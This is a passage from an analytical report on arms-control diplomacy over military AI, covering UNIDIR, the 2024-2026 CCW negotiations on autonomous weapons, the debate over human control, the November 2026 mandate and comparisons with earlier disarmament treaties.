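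The work probably matters most to small delegations. A foreign ministry with one or two officials covering every disarmament issue cannot employ its own machine learning specialist. If UNIDIR explains the technology to those officials, they can judge larger states' proposals for themselves and are less likely to leave the discussion to the few governments with in-house experts.

UNIDIR cannot require governments to answer its questions or follow its recommendations. Its recommendations take effect only when governments put them into a resolution, a summit text or their own rules. UNIDIR also depends on donors. If a study concluded that one of the five nuclear powers was using AI recklessly, that government could stop funding the institute. Nothing suggests that this has happened, but the possibility might make researchers more careful about naming countries.

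UNIDIR is useful before and alongside a negotiation, but much less useful when states have to accept a limit. Geiss said at A Coruña that future efforts would need to be coherent as UN processes grew. As a practical first step, UNIDIR planned its own conference on AI, security and ethics for the two days after the June exchanges, when many delegates would already be in Geneva.

### Companies as advisers and as subjects of the rules

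Geiss argued that companies' choices in design and development determine whether military AI is reliable and can operate within international law, which is one reason to involve them. Another is that officials who never speak to developers may write rules that nobody can apply, such as requiring an explanation that the software cannot produce.

SIPRI (2026) acted on this argument in September, when it held a closed two-day meeting of defence and foreign ministries, companies, academics, the Red Cross, NATO and UNIDIR. They discussed how far the law of war is considered when military AI is designed and bought. Two months later, in its essay on industry engagement, SIPRI warned of regulatory capture, in which companies gain undue influence over the rules meant to govern them. Though it did not want to exclude companies, it argued that states can keep the formal right to decide and still lose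 their independence if they know too little to set the terms of the discussion or to weigh what companies tell them.

UNIDIR's industry project shows how that could happen. At A Coruña, UNIDIR and the UN human rights office launched a Framework of Responsible Industry Behaviour, which will offer companies voluntary guidelines. UNIDIR was still looking for collaborators in February and still developing the guidelines in October. Early collaborators from Microsoft, Hitachi America and the Japan Defense Technology Foundation joined a closed-door meeting at the summit. The meeting followed the Chatham House rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it.

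UNIDIR says that collaboration implies neither endorsement nor a binding commitment. A company can therefore help write the guidelines and then decline to follow them. Companies may not take part on stricter terms, and they may describe failures more honestly in a confidential meeting. But outsiders will find it hard to tell whether a weak provision reflects a technical limit or a commercial preference.

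There are some protections. The human rights office has no commercial interest in weapons, and UNIDIR has said that civil society and academic experts will work on the project alongside governments and companies. UNIDIR could do more by publishing drafts and recording which organisations asked for which changes. Training officials also helps, because diplomats who understand how a system works are harder to mislead about it.

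Governments can also use procurement to make companies follow the guidelines. A defence ministry is usually the customer, so it can write them into a contract, and a developer that wants the sale would have to meet them even without a treaty. UNIDIR presents the framework partly as a guide for such purchases, and this is probably the guidelines' best chance of changing what companies do. It works only if the ministry has enough expertise to check that the software complies, and if the company needs the contract more than the ministry needs the software.

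## 2023 to November 2026: the CCW agrees a text on autonomous weapons but not its legal form

The 2023 mandate required the CCW's group on autonomous weapons to write "a set of elements of an instrument", without prejudging the instrument's nature, and report to the Seventh Review Conference in 2026. An "instrument" can be a protocol, a political declaration or a list of good practices, so delegations could argue about the contents and leave the legal form for later. They finished the text in September 2026 but failed to agree on its legal form in November.

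Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* lists 2024 and 2025 as the first period of work. The parties added two sessions for 2026 at their annual meeting in November 2025, which Reaching Critical Will timed at 31 minutes. The group met formally for 30 days in total, ten in each year from 2024 to 2026.

### In den Bosch and the rolling text

Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch disarmament ambassador in Geneva, chaired the group throughout. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, he told a preparatory meeting for the Review Conference that delegations submitted proposals at the first session of 2024. He then combined these with the group's earlier work into what diplomats call a rolling text, a single draft that he presented at the second session and kept revising for two years.

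The December 2025 version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) opens with the rule that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". A delegation could therefore accept a paragraph provisionally and withdraw its agreement if it disliked the rest. This made it easier to agree on single points, but it also meant that almost any of them could be reopened in the last week.

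The draft had numbered boxes, each on one subject, such as the description of the weapons or the rules specific to them. In den Bosch held informal consultations between sessions, including with states outside the CCW and with NGOs. By January 2026 he was urging delegations to stop raising new ideas and look for solutions, according to *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026). He also planned to open the March session directly on the text, without a general debate. At the last session, UNIDIR ran morning workshops in which delegates worked through realistic scenarios and discussed how humanitarian law would apply.

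In January, a few participants argued that the word "identify" would narrow the draft's description of a weapon that can "identify, select and engage" a target. A manufacturer might claim, for instance, that its drone only chooses among objects that a person has already identified. Others objected to a clause that let states develop and acquire prohibited systems for training and for working out countermeasures. In den Bosch said he had taken the clause from the Convention on Cluster Munitions. Critics replied that the convention, unlike the draft, is a binding ban and requires states that use the exception to report on it.

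Support for turning the draft into a treaty grew. Reaching Critical Will (2025) reported that 42 states declared in September 2025 that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text. By August 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70, including 66 CCW parties. In den Bosch was cautious. ThePrint reported him saying in March that the UN Secretary-General's 2026 deadline for a binding instrument would realistically be missed, and that even non-binding elements were hard to agree.

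### Which weapons the September text covers

The group adopted its report on the evening of Friday 4 September 2026, after In den Bosch suggested that delegates "stop the clock", a diplomatic fiction that lets a meeting run past its deadline. The report describes the weapons, states the law that applies to them, and sets out prohibitions, requirements for human control, measures to reduce risk, and provisions on responsibility.

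The description, one of the last parts to be settled, depends on what a system can do. A few hours before the group adopted the text without a vote, In den Bosch stated for the United Nations record that he understood the words "is capable of" to apply to the whole paragraph, and that neither what a system was designed for nor its primary function matters. The group had considered proposals based on those criteria but had not adopted them. So a drone that soldiers normally fly by remote control would still be covered if it can also find and attack targets on its own.

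A second part of the description deals with the choice of targets. In den Bosch distinguished between a group of targets that an attack's planners have chosen, such as a particular formation, and a category within which the system decides what to attack. The description would cover a drone sent into a valley to attack any tanks it finds, but apparently not a missile sent against a column of tanks that an officer has identified.

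This description is useful and fairly broad, because a government cannot avoid it by saying that it built a weapon for some other purpose. The ICRC (2026) had called the July draft's version "workable and principled" and asked states not to narrow it. But the agreed description is only a working one, so states can adopt a different one if they negotiate a treaty.

### What it would prohibit and regulate

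The text takes the two-tiered approach that many delegations had favoured since the early 2020s. France told the preparatory meeting that the report confirmed this structure of prohibitions and regulations.

The prohibitions mostly apply existing law to new weapons. An autonomous weapon that could not distinguish soldiers from civilians in any setting was already unlawful, and the text makes that explicit. The text does not include the ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Several participants had asked for such a ban in January, and in August the ICRC listed further elements it wanted, but none of the changes In den Bosch announced in the final week added one.

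For weapons that remain lawful, states agreed that control and human judgement are necessary to comply with the law. Italy's delegate noted that people may exercise them directly or indirectly. This would allow a commander to set the limits of an attack in advance without watching each strike. The text also provides for legal reviews of new weapons and measures to reduce risk throughout a system's life, including safeguards on reliability and bias. It must be possible to understand how the weapon will be used and what effects to expect. The last group of provisions covers human responsibility and accountability.

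The wording on legal reviews seems to have become stronger, even as delegations weakened other parts of the draft. In January some participants had complained that the draft treated the reviews as a recommendation. By 4 September the paragraph on reviews seems to have contained the word "must", since Turkey included it in a list of paragraphs where it wanted that word qualified.

### What delegations cut or softened

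In den Bosch circulated a revised draft on Thursday 3 September, with a day and a half left. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records his explanation of the changes.

| Subject | Change | His reason |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacture and related matters | Deleted the paragraph | Some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might weaken existing duties |
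| Understanding the weapon | States must ensure that it can be understood, not that it is | Understanding is difficult to guarantee |
| Applicable law | Removed a reference to technology | Some rules apply only to particular weapons |
| States' individual duties | Reworded several paragraphs | States have different obligations |
| Another paragraph in the package on the role of humans | Aligned it with the CCW's preamble | Every party has already accepted the preamble |

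The first change is the most serious, and Austria and Brazil regretted it. A rule on use limits what an army may do in an attack, whereas a rule on manufacture would apply years earlier, before anyone had paid for the weapon or trained with it. The chair, Robert in den Bosch, said the subject might return in negotiations on an instrument. The undecided legal form also affected the contents. Choosing between "shall" and "should" would have hinted at whether delegations were writing a treaty, so the chair dropped the paragraph.

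The text lost more provisions in the last two days. Austria told the preparatory meeting the following week that "a few delegations" had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. Panama regretted that the text neither gave practical guidance on applying human judgement and control nor addressed ethics. Armenia had wanted it to cover transfers of the weapons and the risk that they end up in the wrong hands.

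France listed four technical gaps:

- legal reviews of systems that someone has modified;
- limits on a system's ability to change the parameters of its own mission;
- the technical requirements for testing;
- how to put accountability into practice.

The first two matter a good deal for weapons that use machine learning. An army may update a drone's software many times after its lawyers have approved it, and they can learn little about the latest version from a review of the original. The United States also listed the review of modifications as unfinished work and said the group had run out of time.

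Turkey joined the consensus while accepting few commitments. Its delegate stated for the record that the text created no new legal obligations, that "must" only reflected duties a state already had, and that the requirement for human judgement did not mean constant direct control. Turkey also said that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding instrument, or require anyone to share source code or training data. Other states did not have to accept this reading, but the report's recommendations were also cautious. The group asked the Review Conference to endorse the elements "without prejudice to the result of future discussions", and left the next mandate to be decided by consensus.

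Even so, the agreement was an achievement. In 2022 the delegations could put little more than a list of their own proposals into a report. Four years later, Russia, the United States, China, India and Austria all accepted the same description of the weapons and the same principle that people must exercise judgement and control. In den Bosch was generous in calling the result "monumental", but the United States was right that the group had long been unable to agree on a common description.

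### Positions before the Review Conference

At the preparatory meeting nearly every delegation praised the text, but they disagreed about what to do next. Austria wanted a mandate to negotiate a protocol and said another round of discussion would solve nothing. South Africa also asked for a clear negotiating mandate. Switzerland wanted a legally binding instrument but was open to combining it with politically binding parts. France preferred negotiations and was willing to look for something everyone could accept.

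Russia saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and said the group should "remain a forum for discussions". India wanted more time for deliberation and for states to compare how they applied the agreed elements at home. The United States asked for a mandate of several years, with more sessions each year and subgroups on legal and technical questions. There was a practical case for this because the gaps in the text are mostly technical, but it would also have delayed a decision on legal form for several years.

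Panama proposed cutting the group's meetings to at most five days a year if the parties only repeated the old mandate.

Outside the CCW, most of the pressure was for faster action. In August the UN Secretary-General and the president of the ICRC renewed a joint call for binding rules. They said the November conference offered "the clearest path available", according to ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*.

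The UN General Assembly had also passed a resolution on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. In the 2025 text it reaffirmed that no one may use a weapon that cannot comply with humanitarian law, and welcomed the work of the CCW group. It also recognised that new technologies might help to protect civilians in some circumstances, which made the text easier for states with active weapons programmes to support. The October 2026 resolution received 163 votes in the First Committee, but fewer governments supported a treaty. By the middle of the Review Conference, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* put the number that supported a binding instrument, or were at least open to one, at 98. The difference of 65 is a rough measure of how many governments would endorse concern about the weapons but not a protocol.

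### The Seventh Review Conference, 16 to 21 November 2026

Russia had promised in September to work constructively. But on the opening day of the conference it blocked the agenda in a dispute over the rights of observers, as Arete News reported. Observers, such as international organisations and campaign groups, attend CCW meetings without being parties to the treaty. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *You cannot hold a machine accountable* that Russia kept observers out, including the European Union. The conference could not formally take up its business without an agreed agenda, so delegates continued informally.

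Russia had used similar tactics in 2022. They give a reluctant state an easy way to delay talks on a treaty without rejecting it directly, because arguments over who may attend take up time meant for discussing the treaty.

The substantive disagreement was over how long the next mandate should last and what it should produce. Seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) wanted to negotiate a binding treaty within one year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which relays a Guardian report. Peru, whose ambassador chaired the committee on autonomous weapons, proposed working towards a binding protocol over two years.

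Britain, France and Germany looked for a middle position. France suggested a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany suggested an "international instrument" instead of a protocol. Britain was probably the most reluctant of the three. Two EU diplomats named it among the countries that resisted binding rules, along with the United States, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel.

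The United States proposed five more years of talks, leading to optional guidelines. In September it had said that time was needed and had spoken of developing an instrument, without specifying its legal force. The proposal for optional guidelines was consistent with its opposition to binding rules in the CCW for more than a decade.

Delegates reached agreement at about 4:30 a.m. on Saturday 21 November. The parties will "elaborate" an instrument on autonomous weapons by consensus. The group of experts will meet in March 2027 and again in August and September, and will report in 2028. The decision leaves open whether the instrument should be legally binding. Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria had softened their demands in the final hours because, a Brazilian diplomat told Politico, they feared leaving with nothing.

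### How much the new mandate is worth

The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador had presided, called the mandate "a significant step forward in the field of humanitarian disarmament" in a statement reproduced in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). The campaign group Stop Killer Robots, however, said the "watered-down mandate" set out no clear path to a binding instrument, and Human Rights Watch complained that technology was advancing faster than the talks (The New Indian Express, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026). The ICRC, which had asked for binding rules within a year, said it regretted the outcome.

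Much of the reporting focused on the change from "negotiate" to "elaborate". Julien Thöni, the conference president, confirmed that some countries had objected to "negotiate". But "elaborate" does not rule out a treaty. In 2019 the General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the committee produced a binding treaty five years later. The choice of verb matters less than the fact that the CCW parties left the legal form open, asking only for an instrument, whereas the Assembly had specified a convention.

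The group's mandates have moved somewhat closer to an instrument. In 2021 it was to elaborate "possible measures", in 2023 to formulate "elements of an instrument", and in 2026 to elaborate the instrument itself. The group also now starts with an agreed text, which it did not have in 2021 or 2023. Thöni expected the work to establish which weapons humanitarian law forbids and which ones states may use under regulation. A state that wanted to reopen the description of the weapons would have to explain why it had accepted that description in 2026.

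The criticism is stronger on the main point, legal form, because all parties must still agree on the result and neither the United States nor Russia has given any sign of accepting a binding one. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) blamed them, along with Israel, for the weakness of the agreement. Two more years of work may fill the technical gaps in the September text, and even if the text stays voluntary, armed forces could use it when they write manuals or review weapons. The most likely outcome in 2028 is a better text and the same argument about whether it should be a treaty, unless the United States or Russia changes its policy or a large group of states decides to go ahead without them.

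### Going ahead without consensus

Supporters of a treaty have three ways to do this, one of which stays within the CCW. Under Article 8 of the convention, any party can propose an additional protocol, and if a majority of the parties agree, the UN must convene a conference on it. Stop Killer Robots pointed to this option in August as a fallback if consensus failed, and Panama asked the preparatory meeting to explore it.

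By August, 66 of the 128 parties had said they were ready to negotiate on the existing text, one more than the majority needed to request a conference under Article 8. Some of them may have meant only negotiations that everyone had agreed to, and might not sign a request over Russian and American objections. Even if a conference met, it would have to adopt a new protocol by consensus, as states did with the convention itself, so the opponents could attend and block the result.

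The other two routes are outside the CCW. The General Assembly could vote to open treaty negotiations, as it did on nuclear weapons. Or willing governments could hold their own talks, as they did under Canada's lead for the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines and Norway's for the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. Both treaties had much stronger rules than the CCW could have produced, with complete bans and deadlines for destroying stockpiles, and governments agreed on them quickly because nobody could veto the text.

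The drawback was that the United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. Supporters argue that such bans still affect countries outside them, because a weapon most countries have outlawed becomes awkward to sell, use alongside allies or defend in public. India seemed to have something like this in mind when it asked the preparatory meeting to avoid the "stigmatization" of emerging technologies. But stigma has its limits when governments feel threatened. Several European states that had belonged to the landmine treaty for years have recently left it because they fear Russia.

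The landmine precedent is also an imperfect fit for autonomous weapons. Landmines could be banned as a class, whoever laid them, and campaigners could show the public how they harmed farmers and children long after a war. Under the two-tiered approach, some autonomous weapons would stay lawful, and the same drone might be lawful in an empty stretch of sea but unlawful in a town. Negotiators outside the CCW could choose a simpler ban, for instance on weapons that target people. That ban would lack the support of many governments that are developing those weapons, and perhaps of some that want rules but also want to keep their options open.

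Even strong supporters of a treaty disagree about whether to move the talks to another forum. South Africa, which wanted a negotiating mandate in November, warned in September that splitting the discussion between forums could deepen divisions. South Korea said that any process should include all the major states. Russia, which can block decisions in the CCW, called discussion in other forums counterproductive.

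A treaty without the military powers would be worth having if the aim is to bind the many states that might buy autonomous weapons in the next decade and to set a standard that other states would be embarrassed to breach, but it would do little about the weapons that the United States, Russia and China build for themselves. The new mandate makes it harder to find a government to lead a separate process before 2028, because any country asked can say that the CCW group is still working.

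## What the officials carried over from earlier arms control

Thirteen years after the CCW took up autonomous weapons, its parties had agreed on a text but not on its legal form, and they planned more meetings. A diplomat who had worked on chemical weapons in the 1980s would have recognised most of this process, including the chair's "rolling text". Officials brought working habits from earlier negotiations, and at least seven of those habits are visible in the AI texts.

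| Method | Earlier agreement | AI text |
|---|---|---|
| Seek consensus | Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993: negotiators in Geneva built up a rolling text by consensus | CCW rolling text, 2024 to 2026 |
| Postpone definitions and legal form | Outer Space Treaty, 1967: bans nuclear weapons in orbit without defining where space begins | CCW text of September 2026: a "working characterization", for an instrument of unspecified kind |
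| Regulate use rather than capability | Geneva Protocol, 1925: bans using poison gas in war, but not owning it | The same CCW text: rules on use, none on manufacture |
| Argue from international humanitarian law | CCW, 1980: its preamble starts from existing limits on warfare | CCW guiding principles, 2019: humanitarian law applies fully |
| Issue a political declaration when a treaty is out of reach | Hague Code of Conduct, 2002: a voluntary code on ballistic missiles | US declaration, 2023 |
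| Prefer confidence-building measures where verification looks impossible | Biological Weapons Convention: yearly exchanges of information, agreed in 1986 | REAIM Pathways, 2026: voluntary visits and exchanges of methods |
| Count endorsements as progress | Proliferation Security Initiative, 2003: a US-led effort to intercept weapons shipments | Lists of endorsers of the US declaration and the REAIM texts |

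### Consensus and postponement

Negotiating by consensus can produce strong agreements. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans a whole class of weapons and has inspectors, although any delegation could have held it up. But by the end of those talks both the United States and Russia wanted the ban, whereas neither wants a treaty on autonomous weapons.

On 3 September 2026, just after deleting the paragraph on manufacture, Robert in den Bosch told delegates that the report could contain only what 128 parties "collectively can agree to", according to the United Nations transcript. Cuba objected that most of the room supported the paragraph, so it would probably have survived a vote.

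In return, Russia, China, India and the United States all accepted the result. The rule also gave some leverage to states that wanted a stronger text. According to the United Nations record of that afternoon, Norway called the draft a "razor-thin landing zone" and warned that it would struggle to accept anything weaker. Brazil had said much the same that morning.

Putting off the question of legal form made these compromises easier. Portugal's delegate reminded the others that they were not negotiating a treaty, which left "added room for flexibility". India wanted the drafters to choose verbs that would not prejudge the legal form. Earlier in the year, In den Bosch had refused to discuss what should happen after September. According to the United Nations transcript, he left that to the Review Conference.

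Officials also kept their definitions loose. Sari (2026) quotes the chair's description of weapons and components that together "can identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention by a human operator. Delegates adopted it only as a working description. The US declaration is even looser. Steene and Jenks acknowledge that governments interpret "artificial intelligence" and "autonomy" differently, and suggest only that AI may mean the ability to do tasks that would otherwise need human intelligence.

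The Outer Space Treaty suggests when a treaty can work without an agreed definition. States still have not agreed where space begins, but this hardly matters because no state wants to station a nuclear weapon near the boundary. The definition matters more for autonomous weapons, because the borderline cases include drones that armies are buying now. Turkey accepted the September description as merely "descriptive", and could reopen the argument as soon as another state proposed attaching obligations to that description.

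### Rules on use, taken from existing law

The Geneva Protocol banned the use of poison gas but left governments free to keep it, and several major powers did. A general ban on possessing chemical weapons came nearly seventy years later. The September text also deals with use first. It describes autonomous weapons by their capabilities, but its rules cover how armed forces use them.

Rules on use are less demanding for governments, since an army can accept them without opening its laboratories or giving up a research programme. They may also leave out more for AI than they did for gas, because engineers settle much of what a drone will attack when they choose its training images, long before a commander switches it on. The final text contains no references to design and development, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026).

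Humanitarian law gave the delegates common ground because every party already accepted its basic rules, but it also limited the subject. Pakistan and Bangladesh wanted to mention other international law too, including state responsibility, while Israel wanted humanitarian law alone. The United States proposed "rules of international law applicable in armed conflict", which Norway thought would still cover human rights law where that applies in war. In den Bosch later summarised the agreed text in almost the same words as the American proposal. Human Rights Watch thinks the result covers only humanitarian law, but each government can keep its own reading.

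New rules are hard to establish when the debate is about existing law. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) asked states to limit autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. Without that limit, a drone might class a civilian bus as a target while soldiers are using it in the morning, then strike it in the afternoon after they have returned it. Current law lets forces attack the bus while it carries troops, so the proposed limit would go further than existing law. An earlier draft included the limit, but the July 2026 draft did not. The ICRC wanted it restored so that the text would not "merely restate" humanitarian law.

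The legal approach also led to the removal of the engineers' vocabulary. At one stage the rolling text required a weapon's effects to be adequately "predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to the people responsible for using it. Those words were gone by January 2026, when Human Rights Watch asked for their return in its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026). The ICRC found all four ideas in the July draft. On 3 September In den Bosch acknowledged that some delegations did not regard such terms as agreed under humanitarian law, and Chile complained that "explainable" no longer appeared with the other three. According to Human Rights Watch, the final text contains none of the four.

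The remaining requirement is that people can understand a weapon's use and expected effects. Lawyers can apply that requirement, but it is much less obvious how engineers would test whether something "can be understood" than how they would measure how often a system repeats the same behaviour under the same conditions, or check whether its logs allow someone to reconstruct an attack.

### Declarations, voluntary measures and head counts

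Countries that join the Hague Code of Conduct promise to announce missile launches in advance and to report each year on their missile programmes. More than 90 joined at the start, but China, Iran, North Korea and Pakistan have stayed out. The US declaration on military AI had much the same strengths and weaknesses.

The Biological Weapons Convention has had confidence-building measures since 1986, but for much of that time fewer than half of its parties have filed their yearly return. According to CBW Events, a working group was still negotiating changes to the measures in 2026. The visits and exchanges in the REAIM Pathways could also have low participation, since no state has to take part. A government that stays silent may have something to hide or may only be short of staff.

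Officials may have given up on verification too early. Inspectors probably cannot establish what a drone's software will do in every situation, but they could check whether a legal review took place, or whether the version in service is the one the lawyers saw. Under the US declaration, even records are open only to a state's own defence personnel.

The State Department has long publicised the number of countries that endorse the Proliferation Security Initiative, now more than 100. RSIS uses the REAIM lists similarly, calling endorsement a "barometer" of support for limits on military AI. Such numbers are easy to collect and help to recruit more governments, but they give San Marino the same weight as they would give China, and governments don't have to show that their armed forces changed anything.

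Campaigners also count supporting states. In September 2026, Human Rights Watch counted 76 that supported treaty negotiations, 70 of them CCW parties. This count matters more than most because a majority of the parties can call for a conference on a new protocol, whereas endorsements of a voluntary text do not trigger any formal step.

### How "meaningful human control" became "control and human judgement"

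The American phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", came first, in the Pentagon's 2012 directive. The word "appropriate" lets the level vary, so the United States could keep a ship's defence gun that fires at incoming missiles without anyone approving each shot.

The NGO Article 36 brought "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013, and states that wanted a treaty took it up. Article 36 (2016) explained that control had to be substantial because governments might otherwise define "an attack" so broadly that a commander's legal judgement meant nothing. An officer might approve a week of strikes across a province as a single attack. The NGO's key elements of control included predictable technology, accurate information for the user and "a potential for timely intervention". The last was a problem for states with fast air defences or plans for drones that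 operate out of radio contact.

It was also hard to say how much control was meaningful. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) found most definitions either too permissive or too restrictive. Under the Dutch approach, commanders exercised control when they planned an attack, which was little help if the weapon then came across a target nobody had planned for. At the other extreme, some authors wanted one strict standard for every autonomous weapon and every use.

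In the 2019 guiding principles, states used "human–machine interaction" instead of either phrase. The United States could accept the term because it did not mention control, and supporters of human control could accept it because it kept the subject on the agenda. Taken literally, however, the term is broad enough to include just switching a machine on.

iPRAW, the international panel of scientists, had a way round the problem, which was to let the kind of control depend on the situation. Against incoming shells, good design and continued supervision might be enough. If the same system then fired back at the source of the shells, somebody would first have to find out what else was there and make a legal judgement.

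By November 2024 the rolling text prohibited the use of weapons that operated without "context-appropriate human control and judgement", according to Digital Watch. Later versions put "judgement" before "control". The word "judgement" suited the United States, "human control" suited Norway and Pakistan, and "context-appropriate" suited owners of air-defence systems. Human Rights Watch (2025) still wanted "meaningful", but called the new concept related and agreed that absolute control was unnecessary. It found it hard to say whether indirect control could be enough, because nobody had defined "direct" and "indirect".

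In the December 2025 draft, In den Bosch moved the phrase from the part that restated existing law to the part on autonomous weapons. Acheson reported the change from In den Bosch's briefing the following month. A government that denied any existing duty of human control could now read the phrase as a proposal for these weapons only.

He made the last change in the final session. The draft by then referred to "human judgement and control", with a separate paragraph on context. In den Bosch proposed to reverse the order, to "control and human judgement", so that "human" no longer clearly applied to "control". The United Nations transcript shows how much delegations read into this:

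- Israel supported the change because the old phrase invited people to think of continuous supervision, whereas judgement could also go into a system's design or the decision to activate it.
- The United Kingdom said that people were only one of the means of control that the law might require, and that others could be in the system itself.
- Pakistan objected that the new order might suggest that "a machine could control itself".
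- Norway considered "human judgement and control" already "a major concession", but was willing to reverse it if the surrounding paragraphs kept the substance.
- Greece preferred the old wording and accepted the new one because the text made clear that humans exercise the control.

The more important disagreement was about what people must be able to do after they activate a weapon. Ireland proposed that they should "retain the capacity to give effect" to their judgement throughout the weapon's operation. Singapore replied that no one could intervene in the few seconds that an air-defence system has to react. Norway took the proposal to mean that if the law requires a new judgement at some point, a person must be able to apply it to the weapon, not that control must be constant. Pakistan distinguished a commander's care from the capacity to act, since a careful commander could still launch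 a weapon that nobody can stop.

The ICRC tried to bring the two sides together by arguing that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects rather than the weapon itself. A commander could do this before launch by limiting the area, duration and types of target.

Suppose that a commander sends a drone to hunt tanks in an empty valley for six hours, and refugees arrive in the fourth hour. Article 36 would want someone to be able to intervene in time. Under the American phrase, sound judgement at launch might be enough. The September text requires "control and human judgement", which Norway would take to mean that the commander must be able to act on the new facts. Norway and Turkey both joined the consensus on the text, although Turkey denied for the record that the words set any new legal standard (its full statement is in the United Nations transcript).

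Each revision made the phrase easier to accept and less demanding. "Meaningful" disappeared, "context-appropriate" moved elsewhere, and "human" now appears only beside "judgement". UNODA lists a 1 September side event whose title referred to "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'". In substance, the agreed position is closer to the Dutch approach that Amoroso and Tamburrini criticised than to the one campaigners wanted.

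### Do these methods suit AI?

When In den Bosch presented the report to the preparatory meeting, he argued that the CCW had long allowed states with different security interests and technology to "engage directly with one another", and that the value of the work went "well beyond the report itself". The United Kingdom called the CCW "uniquely suited" to the subject. Both statements are in the United Nations transcript.

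The change in vocabulary gives this claim some support. In 2019 the United States would not accept "human control" as a stand-alone phrase in the group's report. In September 2026 Pakistan welcomed an American proposal that people should give effect to their judgements "through direct or indirect control". Russia told the preparatory meeting that human control was an important element in complying with the law, though it wanted each state to choose the methods. Delegations that share a vocabulary can at least find out where they disagree, though they can also use it to avoid doing so, as Turkey and Norway showed.

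Critics object to the consensus rule, which gives every state a veto. Stop Killer Robots complained, in a statement carried in Sharing4Good's *Cross-regional group of states ready to start treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons*, that a few states had abused the rule and that delegations weakened strong language to get agreement. In August 2026 it also warned that the growing focus on legal compliance could push aside the wider importance of human control. A weapon might comply with the law and still kill people without anyone having decided to kill them.

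The talks took twelve years to get from the first expert meeting to an agreed description of the weapons, and armies began using some of them in the meantime. But a faster procedure would probably have produced a text that the United States and Russia would not have signed, so the critics and defenders really disagree about how much it matters that those two countries sign.

The difficulty of checking compliance has more to do with AI itself, since an army can change a drone's software after any inspection, whatever forum sets the rules. That difficulty makes the loss of testable words such as "traceable" more serious, because records of how a system behaved are among the few things an outsider could examine later.

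The methods carried over from earlier arms control work reasonably well for rules on when a commander may launch a weapon, because armed forces already have lawyers, manuals and a chain of command to apply them. They are much less useful for deciding how a company should build and test the software.

### Staff, outside advice and careers

A delegation with only one person on the subject would have had to miss part of the final session or work through it without a break. UNIDIR held workshops from 8:30 to 10 on four mornings, formal meetings followed, campaigners held events at lunchtime, and In den Bosch took the paragraphs on human control into informal talks in the evening. Missions in Geneva also cover several treaties at once. In 2026 Peru supplied both the facilitator for the biological weapons talks on confidence-building measures and the chair of the CCW committee on autonomous weapons.

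Egypt and Turkey were the only states to submit papers of their own to the expert group that year, according to UNODA's list. Most governments instead proposed changes to the chair's draft, which is quicker but leaves much of the thinking to the chair's team.

Delegates have long taken outside advice. Brazil brought diplomats, companies and academics together in Rio de Janeiro to help delegations prepare for the 2020 talks, according to a volume from FUNAG, a foundation of Brazil's foreign ministry. UNIDIR (2023) counted 15 in-depth studies on autonomous weapons since 2013, mostly on questions the expert group had identified. In 2026 UNIDIR added a field manual with scenarios on land, at sea and in the air, and SIPRI briefed delegates on how defence ministries buy military AI.

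The group did not always follow the advice it received. In 2017 an invited speaker named Bezombes recommended that it consider only future, fully autonomous weapons outside any military hierarchy, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 5, No. 3*. The group eventually chose a much broader description. Larry Lewis, who directed a centre on autonomy and AI at a US research organisation, held views closer to that outcome. Digital Watch's *The human-machine relationship* reports that he told delegates broad human involvement might protect civilians better than having a person make the final decision to fire, because people also make fatal mistakes. Canada, Israel and the United Kingdom later made similar arguments for indirect control.

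Most of these advisers were researchers, lawyers or specialists in military operations. They could explain what a commander needs to know, but had less recent experience building large AI models. Diplomats who depend on them may learn the questions arms control specialists already ask and miss the ones an engineer would raise.

Rotation adds to the problem, because diplomats usually change posts every three or four years. At least seven people chaired the CCW talks between 2014 and 2026. In den Bosch stayed for three years, which may have helped the talks finish with an agreed text. Campaign groups often have more institutional memory than governments. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) shows that Bonnie Docherty, who wrote the group's 2012 report calling for a ban, was still addressing the delegates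 on 1 September 2026.

Defence ministries can keep specialists in place for longer. Shawn Steene's post at the Pentagon covered directed-energy weapons, such as lasers, and autonomous weapons, so he could follow the latter from the department's directive to the US declaration. Chris Jenks, who explained the declaration with him, worked as both an army legal adviser and a law professor. Amandeep Singh Gill, who chaired the expert group as India's disarmament ambassador, became the UN Secretary-General's envoy on technology in 2022, with responsibilities well beyond weapons.

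People who have moved between the two fields have published little about what they had to learn, but the drafts give some idea. In den Bosch knew where to find language that states had already accepted, a skill that transfers directly, and he used the CCW's preamble to settle a disputed paragraph. His borrowing from the Convention on Cluster Munitions worked less well. Under the December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS, states could keep unlawful autonomous weapons for training "only in the minimum quantity necessary" and had to destroy them afterwards. Officials can count cluster bombs in a warehouse and watch someone blow them up. They can do the same with drones, but the software that made the drones unlawful may still be on a server, where anyone with access can copy it.

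## 2023 to 2026: technology ministries and safety institutes take on frontier AI

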